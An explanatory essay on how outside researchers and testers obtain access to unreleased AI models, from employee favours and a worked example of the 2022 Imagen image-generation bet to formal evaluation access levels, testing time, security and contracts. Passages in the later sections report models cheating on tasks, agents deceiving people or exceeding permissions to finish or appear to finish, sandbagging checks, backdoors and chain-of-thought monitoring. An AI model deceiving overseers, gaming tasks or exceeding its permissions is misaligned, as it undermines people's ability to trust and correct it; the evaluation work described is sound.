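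That caption also shows how misleading a single batch can be. Six of the ten photographic images fitted the description, as did five of the ten paintings. In a further attempt, only two images did, though the researchers forgot to record the caption for that attempt and only thought it was probably the same. Someone who asked an employee for one batch could have received any of these results, with nothing to compare it with.

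### Early access for writers

OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Personal early access of this kind falls between a favour and a formal test. The company decides whether to grant access and may impose written terms, but it picks individuals and generally wants their impressions rather than a systematic evaluation.

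In August 2025, Simon Willison, a software developer with a widely read blog, described one such invitation in detail. OpenAI asked him and four other developers to its headquarters without telling him what they would see. He had to sign an NDA and a waiver for video recording. OpenAI paid the five to experiment with GPT-5 for a couple of hours while a professional crew filmed them. Willison named the other four and filed the post with his other disclosures, which also cover free travel, tickets and equipment.

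Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, discloses less detail but does so prominently. His reviews of GPT-5.5, in *Sign of the future*, and of Anthropic's Claude Fable, in *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, both open by mentioning his early access. The Fable review adds that he tested everything except software security, because the model's safeguards essentially ruled that out. This exception matters because most of the discussion of that family of models had been about security. In a post about GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced in *AI 176 Part 1 Doing It Live* (2026), he said the model was very good but disclosed that he had agreed to a request not to share demonstrations until after launch.

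An invitation to one launch does not guarantee an invitation to the next. Willison had no early access to Claude Fable 5 and tried it for five and a half hours on the day of its release in June (Willison, 2026). On 3 September, he was still waiting to use GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether favours are fair

Critics can object that favours depend on whom people know and how kindly they are likely to write. For example, Analytics India Magazine reports that OpenAI limited the first preview of DALL-E 2 to 400 people. Of these, 200 were its own employees and 165 were "company friends", including board members, a few Microsoft employees, and friends and family of staff. Ten were creative professionals, which left about 25 places for researchers. OpenAI said that keeping the group small let its staff review the images and study misuse, but it acknowledged that such a preview could favour certain groups.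 A month later the company began to admit up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022).

Marcus's experience fits the impression among researchers that contacts at OpenAI help. Alexander, who disagreed with him about how far these systems could improve, had received access to some of OpenAI's tools and wrote that it boggled him that Marcus had to go through friends. This doesn't prove that OpenAI kept Marcus out because of his opinions, since it was turning away many other people at the time.

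Companies choose who tests their models before launch, and it is hard to tell how much this affects early reviews. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch* reported that people with early access to GPT-5.6 were "generally enthusiastic". The economist Tyler Cowen said its judgment was excellent. The physician Derya Unutmaz, who was in OpenAI's tester group for the previous model, had called the Pro version of GPT-5.5 an inflection point in a post included in *GPT 5.5 Capabilities and Reactions* (2026). A commentator known as Roon warned that such people are a highly biased group, according to *AI 176 Part 1 Doing It Live*. The models may simply have been good, but telling whether the praise came from their quality or from the choice of testers would require opinions from people the company did not choose, and there are hardly any before launch.

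The main reply to the objection is that a small favour is sometimes the only check available. If Summers-Stay had declined to help because others had no such friend, readers in August 2020 would have relied more heavily on OpenAI's own paper and on people to whom OpenAI had given access. His help made the debate less one-sided by letting a critic without access test the model.

The reply is convincing for modest claims. One clear failure refutes the claim that a model always handles some kind of question, and a favour can be enough to find one. Establishing how often the model fails takes many more runs, on prompts chosen without regard to the answer. Favours also don't help a capable researcher who has no contacts. Helpers can make this fairer by taking requests in public, as Swimmer963 did, so that a stranger has the same chance as a friend.

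### Making a request easy to grant

The outsider should send a short, final list of prompts, since even ten prompts with ten outputs each give the staff member a hundred results to collect. Trying the prompts on a public model first catches mistakes, such as the missing word "juice" that led to a rerun in the GPT-3 tests. The outsider should record any prompts dropped at this stage, because readers will need that record to judge the failures that remain. Settling the wording in advance also protects the staff member from accusations of coaxing the model towards a better or worse answer.

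The request should also state the number of runs, whether the model may search the web or use other tools, and the temperature if the helper can change it. If the helper can't change or disclose the settings, it is still worth writing down "default settings" and the date.

An outsider who asks an employee for help should explicitly request the employer's permission and make it easy to say no. Written permission should cover running the prompts, publishing the outputs and naming the person who helped, since a company might agree to the first and object to the others. An existing user should check the terms of use before running anything, including any rules about which outputs may be published.

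The outsider should ask only for outputs. Asking for hidden reasoning text, or about the model's size, training data or release date, turns a small favour into a request for trade secrets. A manager has less reason to refuse a request that takes two minutes to read and shows exactly what would leave the company. The prompts should also be harmless. Testing whether the model can help with a pathogen or a cyberattack needs a formal agreement, even if the test is a single prompt.

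## A worked example: the Imagen bet of 2022

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader $100 about what image generators could draw within three years. He thought Google's Imagen might win it for him early, but Google had announced the model without opening it to the public. Alexander spent three months finding someone at Google to run five prompts for him. He then announced that he had won, but retracted the claim within weeks. Most of the people involved publicly described what they did, which is rare for a favour.

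### The terms

The disagreement was about compositionality, the ability to work out a sentence's meaning from its parts and how they fit together. DALL-E 2 was weak at it. Alexander had asked for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven holding a key in its mouth sat on a woman's shoulder, and one result showed a creature half human and half raven. He expected a few months of research to fix most such mistakes. A reader called Vitor replied that a real solution might be as hard as building general AI, and offered to bet on it.

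They agreed on five scenes:

- a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth, in stained glass
- a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat, in oils
- a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert, as digital art
- an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick, as a 3D render
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, as pixel art

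A model would draw each scene ten times and pass the scene if at least one image was right in every detail. Alexander would win if a model passed three of the five scenes by 1 June 2025. If the two men disagreed about the images, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

The terms also let Alexander choose which model to test. If neither man could use it, the terms allowed them to persuade someone with access to help.

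### Three months of asking

Google announced Imagen in May 2022 and a second image generator, Parti, in June. Midjourney followed in July and Stable Diffusion in August. Researchers, employees and beta testers helped Alexander try his prompts on the newer models. Google's two models took the longest, and he recalled in *Open Thread 242* that he "went around begging" for someone to run the prompts on them. One Google employee got permission from their bosses and ran the prompts exactly as Alexander had asked. Because Google had approved the favour, he could thank the company openly.

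Alexander announced the result in September, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google had announced Imagen before the two men made their bet, and Alexander thought it had probably been good enough all along. The three months in the title were therefore how long it took a well-known writer to find an employee willing to help, not a sign of very fast progress.

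### The scores he reported

Alexander scored four models. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion passed none of the five scenes, Parti passed two, and Imagen passed three. He forgot to test Midjourney.

Parti also came close to three. It drew another scene correctly in an eleventh image, which Alexander mentioned but did not count. He was right to leave it out, because almost any model will eventually pass if testers keep generating images until one is right.

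Google had set Imagen to refuse to draw people, so Alexander replaced every human in the prompts with a robot. The safety filter still rejected surprisingly many of these harmless requests. The change also made the farmer scene harder to judge, because the robot now had to be recognisable as a farmer. Alexander accepted one that wore a little hat, because the bet had never required robots. He also accepted the cat and the llama, but failed the raven and the fox.

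His readers disagreed about whether the change made the test easier. A model trained on many pictures of men in top hats may put the hat on the man regardless of the prompt, and using a robot avoids that problem. Two readers reported tests of this in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. One gave DALL-E 2 the robot version of the cat scene and got eight images, all with the hat on the robot. Another used DALL-E mini, a much simpler model, with more explicit wording. Two of its nine images with a robot were correct, while all nine with a man had the hat on the man. The substitution evidently helped one model and did little for the other, and nobody outside Google could run the same comparison on Imagen.

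Readers also saw only four of the ten images that the employee had sent for each prompt. Alexander chose the four, always including the one he thought best. He later said that the other six would not have changed much. That may be true, but readers could not check his choice of the best image against the ones he left out. Judging from the published images, several readers gave Imagen 1 or 1.5 out of 5, though some of them expected Alexander to win comfortably by 2025.

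### Ten raters and a retraction

The argument grew until Edwin Chen offered to settle it. Chen runs Surge AI, a company that employs people to judge the output of AI models. Settling the argument was good advertising for the company, but Chen had no obvious reason to want Alexander to lose. He called himself an AI optimist and expected future models to get all five scenes right soon.

Some of Surge AI's raters first had to guess the prompt from the image. None of them mentioned lipstick on the fox, or a farmer or cathedral in the last scene. They described the llama's bell as being around its neck or hanging from its snout, and the raven as being on the robot's head.

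Ten raters then saw each image with its prompt and voted on whether the image was accurate. One image of the cat scene got nine votes out of ten, and two others got seven each. The best llama image split the raters five to five, partly because some did not think the globe near the llama's rear was a bell. The raven, fox and farmer scenes failed outright. Surge AI counted one clear success instead of three, and considered the llama scene an arguable second.

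The raters were more generous once they knew the prompt. When they had to guess it, nobody thought that the robot and the cat were in a factory, but most accepted the setting as a factory after reading that it was supposed to be one. Alexander knew all five prompts and hoped the images would match them, so he could easily have overlooked a detail such as a missing bell.

Surge AI seems to have worked from the images on the blog, since it said Alexander might have sharper versions in which the lipstick was visible. An unpublished image could in principle have changed a verdict, but Alexander had the thirty unpublished images and did not claim that any of them would improve his score.

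In a separate comparison, 20 raters saw images by Imagen and DALL-E 2 for the same robot prompts, without knowing which model had made which. They preferred Imagen on three scenes, though only slightly on the cat scene, and DALL-E 2 on two. This is a much smaller lead than 3 to 0. The two results measure different things, because one set of images can be better than another without containing any image that is completely right, but the raters' preferences weaken the impression that Imagen was far ahead of DALL-E 2.

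In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 245*, Alexander wrote that most people thought one or two scenes matched, not three. He withdrew his claim, apologised to Vitor and added the episode to his public list of mistakes.

### What a best-of-ten test can show

Gary Marcus had objected to the method within days of the announcement, in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* (2022). He argued that ten attempts per scene made the test far too easy, that five scenes were too few, and that Alexander had tried several models and celebrated the one that did best.

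Suppose that a model has the same probability p of getting any one image right, and that the images are independent of one another. The chance that all ten images of a scene are wrong is (1 − p)^10, so the chance that the model passes the scene is

q = 1 − (1 − p)^10.

The chance that it passes three or more of the five scenes, and so wins the bet, is

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵.

The last column of the table gives the chance of winning if the model had only one attempt at each scene.

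| Chance that one image is right | Chance of passing a scene in ten attempts | Chance of winning with ten attempts per scene | Chance of winning with one attempt per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 50% |

Marcus was right about the ten attempts. A model that gets nine images out of ten wrong would still meet the bet's terms about three times in four with ten attempts per scene, but less than once in a hundred times with one.

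The agreed terms allowed the ten attempts, which suit a user who can pick the best image, as Marcus, Davis and Aaronson had noted in their own DALL-E 2 test. But a pass in this bet is weak evidence of how reliably the model understands a sentence.

Three real passes out of five would have been decent evidence that Imagen could sometimes do what DALL-E 2 could not. Marcus compared the test to five coin tosses and wrote that three successes out of five are not much evidence of anything. A fair coin does give three or more heads half the time, but a model that cannot combine the parts of a sentence doesn't have an even chance of drawing a llama with a bell on its tail. If it got one image in a hundred right by luck, it would reach three passes less than 1% of the time.

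A score of three out of five would have left Imagen's actual success rate very uncertain. Any rate from about 2% to about 23% per image would produce a score at least that high, and one at least that low, at least once in twenty tries. By the same test, Surge AI's score of one out of five gives a range of roughly 0.1% to 10%. DALL-E 2's score of zero is compatible with any rate up to about 6%. These ranges overlap, so the bet does not establish a difference between the two models on the corrected score.

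Trying several models also raises the odds of winning. Marcus counted five, but Alexander had scores for only four, and everybody already knew that DALL-E 2 failed, which leaves three new models. If each of them got 5% of images right, independently, the chance that at least one would win is about 69%, compared with 32% for a single model. The bet let Alexander pick the model, so he broke no rule. But when the headline result is the best of several scores, part of it is likely to be luck.

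These figures assume that all five scenes are equally hard, and later data from Surge AI show that this can be badly wrong. *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) reports the number of correct images for each scene. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 got the cat right nine times out of ten, the farmer twice, and the other three scenes never, for a total of 11 correct images out of 50, or 22%. If the rate had been the same for every scene, the model would have had a more than 99% chance of winning the bet. It lost because nine of the 11 correct images were of the cat.

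Allowing ten attempts makes the most difference for a scene that a model draws correctly only now and then, such as the farmer. If the model gets the farmer right two times in ten, a new batch of ten would contain no correct farmer about 11% of the time. In that case, DALL-E 3 would have scored one out of five instead of two. Extra attempts made no visible difference to the raven, the llama or the fox. Readers can see this only because Chen gave the count for each scene, whereas Alexander gave only a total of 3/5.

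### The later rounds

Chen repeated the bet's test in January 2024 because a forecasting contest had asked whether any model would win by the end of 2023. Surge AI drew ten images per scene with DALL-E 3 and ten with Midjourney, and five raters judged them. DALL-E 3 passed two of the five scenes, while Midjourney got none of its 50 images right.

Two images of the astronaut and the fox came close to matching the prompt. In one, the fox wore lipstick but seemed to float in front of the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut held the fox, but it was unclear whether the red on its mouth was lipstick. Chen gave both, without the prompt, to people who write image descriptions for a living, and none of the descriptions he printed mentioned an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, prediction market users, who had put the chance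 of a win at 62%, were furious, and one called Chen an asshole.

In December 2024 Alexander looked at images from a newer version of Imagen and thought they deserved three out of five, which would have won the bet. He could not reach Chen to confirm it, and he had already announced one victory on his own judgement, so he waited for the deadline.

On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts on GPT-4o in ChatGPT. All five scenes passed, with humans in them, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Gwern hesitated only over the colour of the basketball, but he was willing to call it red because the whole image had a yellow tint.

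| Scene | Imagen, Alexander's verdict (September 2022) | Imagen, Surge AI's raters (2022) | DALL-E 3, correct images (January 2024) | GPT-4o (June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven and key | Fail | Fail | 0 of 10 | Pass |
| Cat in top hat | Pass | Pass | 9 of 10 | Pass |
| Llama and bell | Pass | Tied vote | 0 of 10 | Pass |
| Fox in lipstick | Fail | Fail | 0 of 10 | Pass |
| Farmer and basketball | Pass | Fail | 2 of 10 | Pass |
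| Score | 3/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 5/5 |

The five passes in the last column are stronger evidence than they look, because Alexander reports that GPT-4o got every scene right on the first try. A model with a 50% chance of getting each scene right would do that only one time in 32. Alexander now thought the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which he described as blundering into some of the scenes by coincidence. By this time he didn't need anyone inside a lab to run his prompts, and a sceptic could run them on the same product.

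Marcus conceded the bet but argued in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that success on five published prompts did not mean that AI had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so they, or pictures made to match them, could have been in the training data. He also asked GPT-4o for a picture of five characters in a row on a stage, including a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times running.

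Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty. The evidence supports him on this. One reader altered two of Marcus's examples from 2022, an arrangement of coloured blocks and a horse riding a rider, and ChatGPT drew both correctly, although the reader wasn't certain which model drew them. Marcus himself got a correct picture of a scientist in a nightclub with a basketball balanced on a frisbee. Training on the published prompts is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. The wider claim of mastery is much weaker, because Alexander's own post includes a harder prompt that GPT-4o got wrong.

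### Did Google favour a friendly writer?

Marcus also complained in 2022 about access to Imagen. He had repeatedly asked Google to open it to the scientific community and had received no reply. Tristan Thrush, the lead author of a benchmark called Winoground, had publicly offered to help Google run the benchmark on Imagen. The code was ready to use, but almost four months later he was still waiting for an answer. Winoground tests whether a model can match two images to two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding plants". By Marcus's account, it has 1,600 items, people get about 90% right, and none of the models that Thrush's team tested did much better than chance.

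When Alexander's results appeared, Marcus called them a stunt and accused Google of an old publicity trick, in which a company shuts out sceptical scientists and gives a friendly journalist exclusive access. He also guessed that Google had tried Winoground privately and was hiding a bad result.

Alexander replied that he had gone looking for help, and that Google had not deceived him or played any part in the bet beyond saying yes. He said any fault was his own. He added in a tweet that he had never officially been given access, but that a reader who worked at Google had asked to try the prompts for him. He insisted on this because he was grateful that Google sometimes responded to amateurs, and thought that accusing the company of deliberate deception "burns their willingness to do that". Marcus printed both responses below his article and remarked that Google had not shown him or Thrush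 the same courtesy.

Alexander's account of how the favour came about is more believable than Marcus's. He knew whom he had asked, and Marcus offered no evidence that Google had approached Alexander. Other outsiders had access too, since the Berkeley laboratory that Marcus himself had written about got its Imagen output in much the same way. The publicity for Google was mixed, because Alexander told his readers that Imagen had failed two scenes, that Parti had lost, and that the safety filter kept rejecting harmless prompts.

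Neither Alexander nor Marcus had evidence about why Google's managers agreed. Marcus pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive had called Alexander's blog essential reading for people in the industry. The managers may have seen some benefit in pleasing its author, or they may simply have thought that five silly pictures could do no harm. Marcus's guess about a hidden Winoground result was equally unsupported, because companies leave requests unanswered for many reasons, including lack of time.

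Marcus was right that access was unequal, and this was a problem whether or not anybody at Google intended it. The employee who helped Alexander read his blog. Writers whom the staff enjoy reading will find such help more easily than critics will, so a company can end up helping its admirers without deciding to. While Imagen stayed closed, sceptics could examine Alexander's pictures but could not generate new ones.

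Part of the difference may come from the size of the requests. Alexander wanted 50 images from each of two models, while Marcus wanted Google to open Imagen to researchers in general. Size is a weaker explanation in Thrush's case, because Google could have run the benchmark itself and kept the model closed. This would have taken some work, since Imagen generates images and Winoground tests whether a model can match images to captions, but Thrush had offered to help with that.

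Alexander's warning about accusations is plausible too. An employee who has asked the boss for permission, spent time on a stranger's prompts and then read that the company "snookered" that stranger may not volunteer again. But Alexander gave no example of a lab becoming less helpful because of accusations, and he had an interest in keeping such favours available. His warning is also a poor reason to hold back criticism of a test. Marcus aimed his objections to the sample size and scoring at Alexander, not at Google, and Alexander accepted some of them. If everybody had kept quiet to stay on good terms with Google, the claim of three passes might have stood.

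What changed Alexander's mind in the end was Surge AI's count of votes, which accused nobody of anything.

Vitor had the clearest grievance. In 2025 he conceded the bet but pointed out that Alexander had adjusted the terms to suit the models, declared victory, withdrawn the claim, apologised and declared victory again, all without consulting him. Alexander had written that they had both agreed to the robots, but in his own 2022 post he had described the robots as a demand outside the original bet, which fits Vitor's version better. Alexander admitted that he had behaved badly towards "a real person who deserved to be consulted", and apologised. He could have emailed Vitor all ten images for each scene before the first announcement.

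## Agreeing what the tester can use, and for how long

An outsider who relies on a favour gets whatever the helper sends back, but a tester with formal access can negotiate. The tester and the lab have to agree which version of the model the tester gets, which safeguards stay on, how much of the model's inner workings the tester can see or change, which documents the lab shares, how much computing power it provides, and how many days the test can last. Each concession by the lab lets the tester answer more questions but also exposes the lab to more risk.

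### Which version, and how much of it

The final checkpoint is the best guide to how the released product will behave, but it may not exist until shortly before launch. Testing an earlier checkpoint can reveal a problem while the lab still has time to fix it. However, the tester's findings may be out of date by launch, and the lab risks bad publicity for a fault it has already fixed. METR had an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for seven days, according to miclchen. A sensible compromise is to do most of the work on an early checkpoint and repeat the most important tests on the final one.

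Testing a model with its ordinary safeguards shows what a customer could get out of it. Testing a helpful-only version, which the lab has not trained to refuse, shows what someone could do after getting past the safeguards. The lab may also be able to switch off its classifiers, which are separate programs that screen prompts and answers. The danger for the lab is that a dishonest tester, or a thief with the tester's password, could misuse the model. It is best for testers to have both versions. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, according to METR (2026).

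The chain of thought helps testers judge whether a model is doing badly on purpose. For GPT-5, METR had an AI system read the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says this helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be holding back strategically, and also caught the model cheating on many tasks. Labs have a commercial reason to hide the chain of thought, because rivals could use it to train an imitation.

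Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples the tester chooses. It can bring out a dangerous ability that ordinary prompts miss, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. It matters most if customers will be able to fine-tune the model too. If the tester's examples and methods leak, an attacker could learn from them how to remove the safeguards.

White-box access also includes the model's activations (the numbers inside it as it processes a prompt) and gradients (which show how small changes to the model would alter its output). Testers can search these for signs of lying or for a hidden backdoor, a trigger that makes the model misbehave, but they might also use them to reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think labs can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting testers work through an interface or on site.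 The evidence that white-box methods find more comes from open models, and as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside tester who had tried them on a closed one.

### Documents and computing power

Documents about the model help a tester interpret what it does. If a biosecurity tester knows which topics the lab removed from the training data, they can guess where the model will be weak. A full breakdown of the data would be more useful, but would also show competitors how to build something similar. The system prompt, the lab's standing instructions to the model, can reveal that a refusal comes from an instruction. Details of the filters let testers look for gaps, but would let attackers do the same.

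A tester can also ask for the lab's own test results. If they differ from the tester's, somebody has probably made a mistake. Full reports may contain hazardous details, so a lab that does not want to share them can answer questions about them instead. OpenAI has told METR that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results, according to Charnock and colleagues. For GPT-5, OpenAI also answered a new "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its own measurements were not misleading. Answering such questions takes the lab little effort, but the tester has to trust the answers.

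Computing power determines how rare a behaviour the tester can detect. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs. The chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.999^n, so the tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance. A tester whose account has a low request limit may never reach that number.

A tester who can see the probability of each possible next word can avoid many of these runs. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question about half the time. A tester who sees only the answers needs almost 400 runs to measure that rate to within five percentage points, while one who sees the probabilities can read it off a single run. This works for one-word answers, but not for a task that takes the model hundreds of steps.

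Labs often pay for the computing testers use. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments and evaluations, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens, the units of text in which labs measure use. A generous allowance costs the lab money and makes it easier to train an imitation of its model.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels so that labs, testers and governments could describe an arrangement in a few words. Each level includes everything in the one before it. The three levels are part of the wider range they describe, which starts with no access before release.

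| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and outputs, chain of thought, several checkpoints, helpful-only version, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the tester's data, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities, filter responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the tester defines, direct access to the filters |
| Documents | Topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, description of safeguards | Product settings, detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, rules for staff access |
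| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Step changes in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues also use the levels to interpret the European Union's code of practice, which accepts three kinds of method as appropriate access. They match AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods, though they admit that the code is open to other readings. They argue that labs could offer AL2 now, because API access combined with confidentiality agreements would keep the risk low.

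Charnock and colleagues put the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL1. Hurel and colleagues adopted the same three levels four months later but put both items in AL2. A lab and a tester could therefore agree on "AL1" and expect different things, so a written agreement should list each item separately.

The two papers also seem to disagree about fine-tuning. Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, as the riskiest kind of access. Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning in AL2, which they consider unlikely to create significant security risks. The set-up probably explains the difference. A tester who retrains an isolated copy on the lab's servers cannot affect the model that customers use, and Hurel and colleagues themselves recommend this kind of isolation.

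### How many working days

The testing periods on public record fall well short of even AL1. The figure of 20 working days comes from the EU code, where it is described as appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. According to AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, testers often need at least that long for a substantially new system.

Charnock and colleagues expect testers with three weeks or less to find mainly obvious weaknesses. These testers can run the tests they already have but usually can't design new ones, adapt old ones to the model or repeat a run that failed. A longer test lets them do these things, but it also takes up more of the lab staff's time and may delay the launch. The model may also change so much during a long test that the results describe an outdated version.

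| Model | Released | Tester | Stated testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
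| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These times come from miclchen, who quotes the labs' system cards and the testers' own reports. Miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and spot-checked it, so exact figures are best checked against the original documents. The list can't show whether testing times in general are getting shorter, because it covers only tests with a disclosed length and mixes different kinds of test by different organisations. None of the tests in the table lasted 20 working days.

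In April 2025, METR complained that it had tested o3 "over only three weeks". OpenAI's figure of 15 days would match this if it counted working days. Four months later, METR also spent three weeks on GPT-5. It received the first checkpoint four weeks before launch and delivered preliminary results after about 17 working days. METR still called the GPT-5 evaluation a big step forward, listing the review of the model's reasoning and the checklist as the improvements.

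Better information can therefore make up for some of the missing time, as Charnock and colleagues also argue, but a tester with three days still cannot read hundreds of pages of internal reports. A well-hidden backdoor also remains hard to find from outputs alone, however many days the tester has.

A tester given too little time can decline to give a formal assessment, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave Apollo a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. Apollo declined because it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop. This was probably better than running a hurried test, because readers of a system card may be reassured that a tester found nothing without considering how long the test lasted.

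A tester should ask for a fixed number of working days, counted from when the access works. SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 ran for eight days, from 2 to 9 April, but only six of them were weekdays. The tester should also agree in advance what happens if the lab replaces the checkpoint partway through.

### What security the lab may demand

The more material a lab hands over, the more it will care how testers protect it. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. A lab that gives access only through its own servers avoids this danger, but testers still hold passwords, transcripts and confidential documents.

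Hurel and colleagues drew up their security measures with help from 39 experts, including staff from AI companies, testers and cybersecurity specialists. They rate every kind of access as carrying some risk, with ordinary prompting among the safest. They call these ratings indicative. The ratings reflect expert judgement more than recorded incidents, since companies disclose few incidents.

The security measures fall into technical, procedural and contractual groups. Hurel and colleagues assign all the technical ones to the lab, including multifactor login and sealed computing environments that let testers work with sensitive material but not copy it out. The lab and the tester share most of the procedural measures, such as training and screening staff, reviewing logs, and setting rules for storing transcripts. They also share the contractual ones, such as terms on destroying data afterwards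 and reporting a breach.

This division helps small research groups, because the lab provides the most expensive equipment. Hurel and colleagues give no prices, but a team of three could probably manage the following at little cost:

- a physical security key for each person's login
- a short list of who may see the transcripts, and a date for deleting them
- a security training session before the test
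- a promise to tell the lab quickly about a breach or a dangerous finding
- a checklist for closing accounts when the test ends or someone leaves

Continuous monitoring for suspicious activity would be much harder for a small team. The formal security review that Hurel and colleagues suggest before access begins would also be much harder if the lab expects the standard of a large company. The team could ask to do everything inside the lab's own environment, so that it has less to protect, but the lab can then see every prompt, including those designed to catch the model out.

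Staff at METR, a specialist organisation, can log in only with FIDO2, a standard used by physical security keys, and most services accept only approved devices. Researchers can read transcripts only from models they have permission to study, and METR's computers run only approved software, according to METR (2026).

In March 2026, attackers stole a METR key for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security. A stolen key for an unreleased model would have been much more serious. Testers should therefore keep such keys apart from their everyday ones and, as Hurel and colleagues advise, request only the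 access they need for the test.

### Deep access at four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which went beyond the usual test of one model before launch. METR wanted to know what AI agents inside a company could do, whether they might attempt something harmful, and whether anyone would stop them, and it could learn only part of this by running the models.

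METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges to test what the agents could do. One challenge was to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR combined the results with private information about how the companies' staff used agents. The companies also told METR about incidents they had not made public, to help it assess whether agents might attempt harm. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from these and other cases that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or to appear to finish.

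The companies also described their monitoring systems and gave METR some information about how their models were built. From this METR concluded that none of the companies' most capable models could do a long series of reasoning steps without writing them down, which means a monitor that reads the chain of thought can catch a complicated plan. The conclusion also depends on the companies' assurance that they had not deliberately trained the models to make their reasoning look readable.

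This breadth let METR set a limit on the risk without the caveats it had needed in earlier projects. The companies are harder to compare, because METR's *Progress Report* describes most of what they shared as a group and doesn't give the length of the negotiations. The clearest difference it mentions is that a METR researcher spent some weeks working inside Anthropic, which a later section covers. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their confidential evidence could appear in the public one. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether one company was more open than another.

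The exercise took place in February and March 2026. METR's next one took 11 weeks at Anthropic alone and covered several unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That is much longer than any outside test that Charnock and colleagues knew of in January. But METR was studying how far AI had accelerated the company's research and had no launch date to meet, so the exercise's length doesn't show that labs now allow more time before a release.

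In October 2026 Anthropic described its three tiers of access for testers. Testers in the lowest tier carry out narrowly defined investigations, those in the middle tier receive more information, and those in the highest have access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio was in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and METR was in the highest. Even METR could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so METR's readers saw less than METR did.

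## Agreeing confidentiality, payment and the right to publish

A lab and an outside tester normally sign a contract before the tester gets an unreleased model. Its terms protect the lab's secrets, but some can also stop the tester from publishing an embarrassing result. The table shows a strict version of each clause, which limits what the lab can do, and a loose version, which leaves the lab in control.

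| Clause | Strict version | Loose version | How abuse would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Names the secrets it covers and ends on a set date | Covers everything the tester learns, including the contract itself | The tester won't describe the terms, or says nothing about a test known to have taken place |
| Review before publication | The lab has a fixed number of days to flag secrets and suggest corrections | Nothing appears without the lab's written approval | The report comes out long after launch, or its conclusion is milder than its data |
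| Redaction | The tester marks each cut and says whether it affects the conclusion | The lab can make cuts and forbid the tester to mention them | The conclusion rests on evidence that the report leaves out |
| Payment | None, or a fixed sum that the tester discloses | Depends on the result, or stays secret | Somebody else reveals the funding later |
| Ownership of the test | The tester owns the questions and can use them on any model | The lab owns them and decides who else may see them | One lab can practise on questions that its rivals have never seen |
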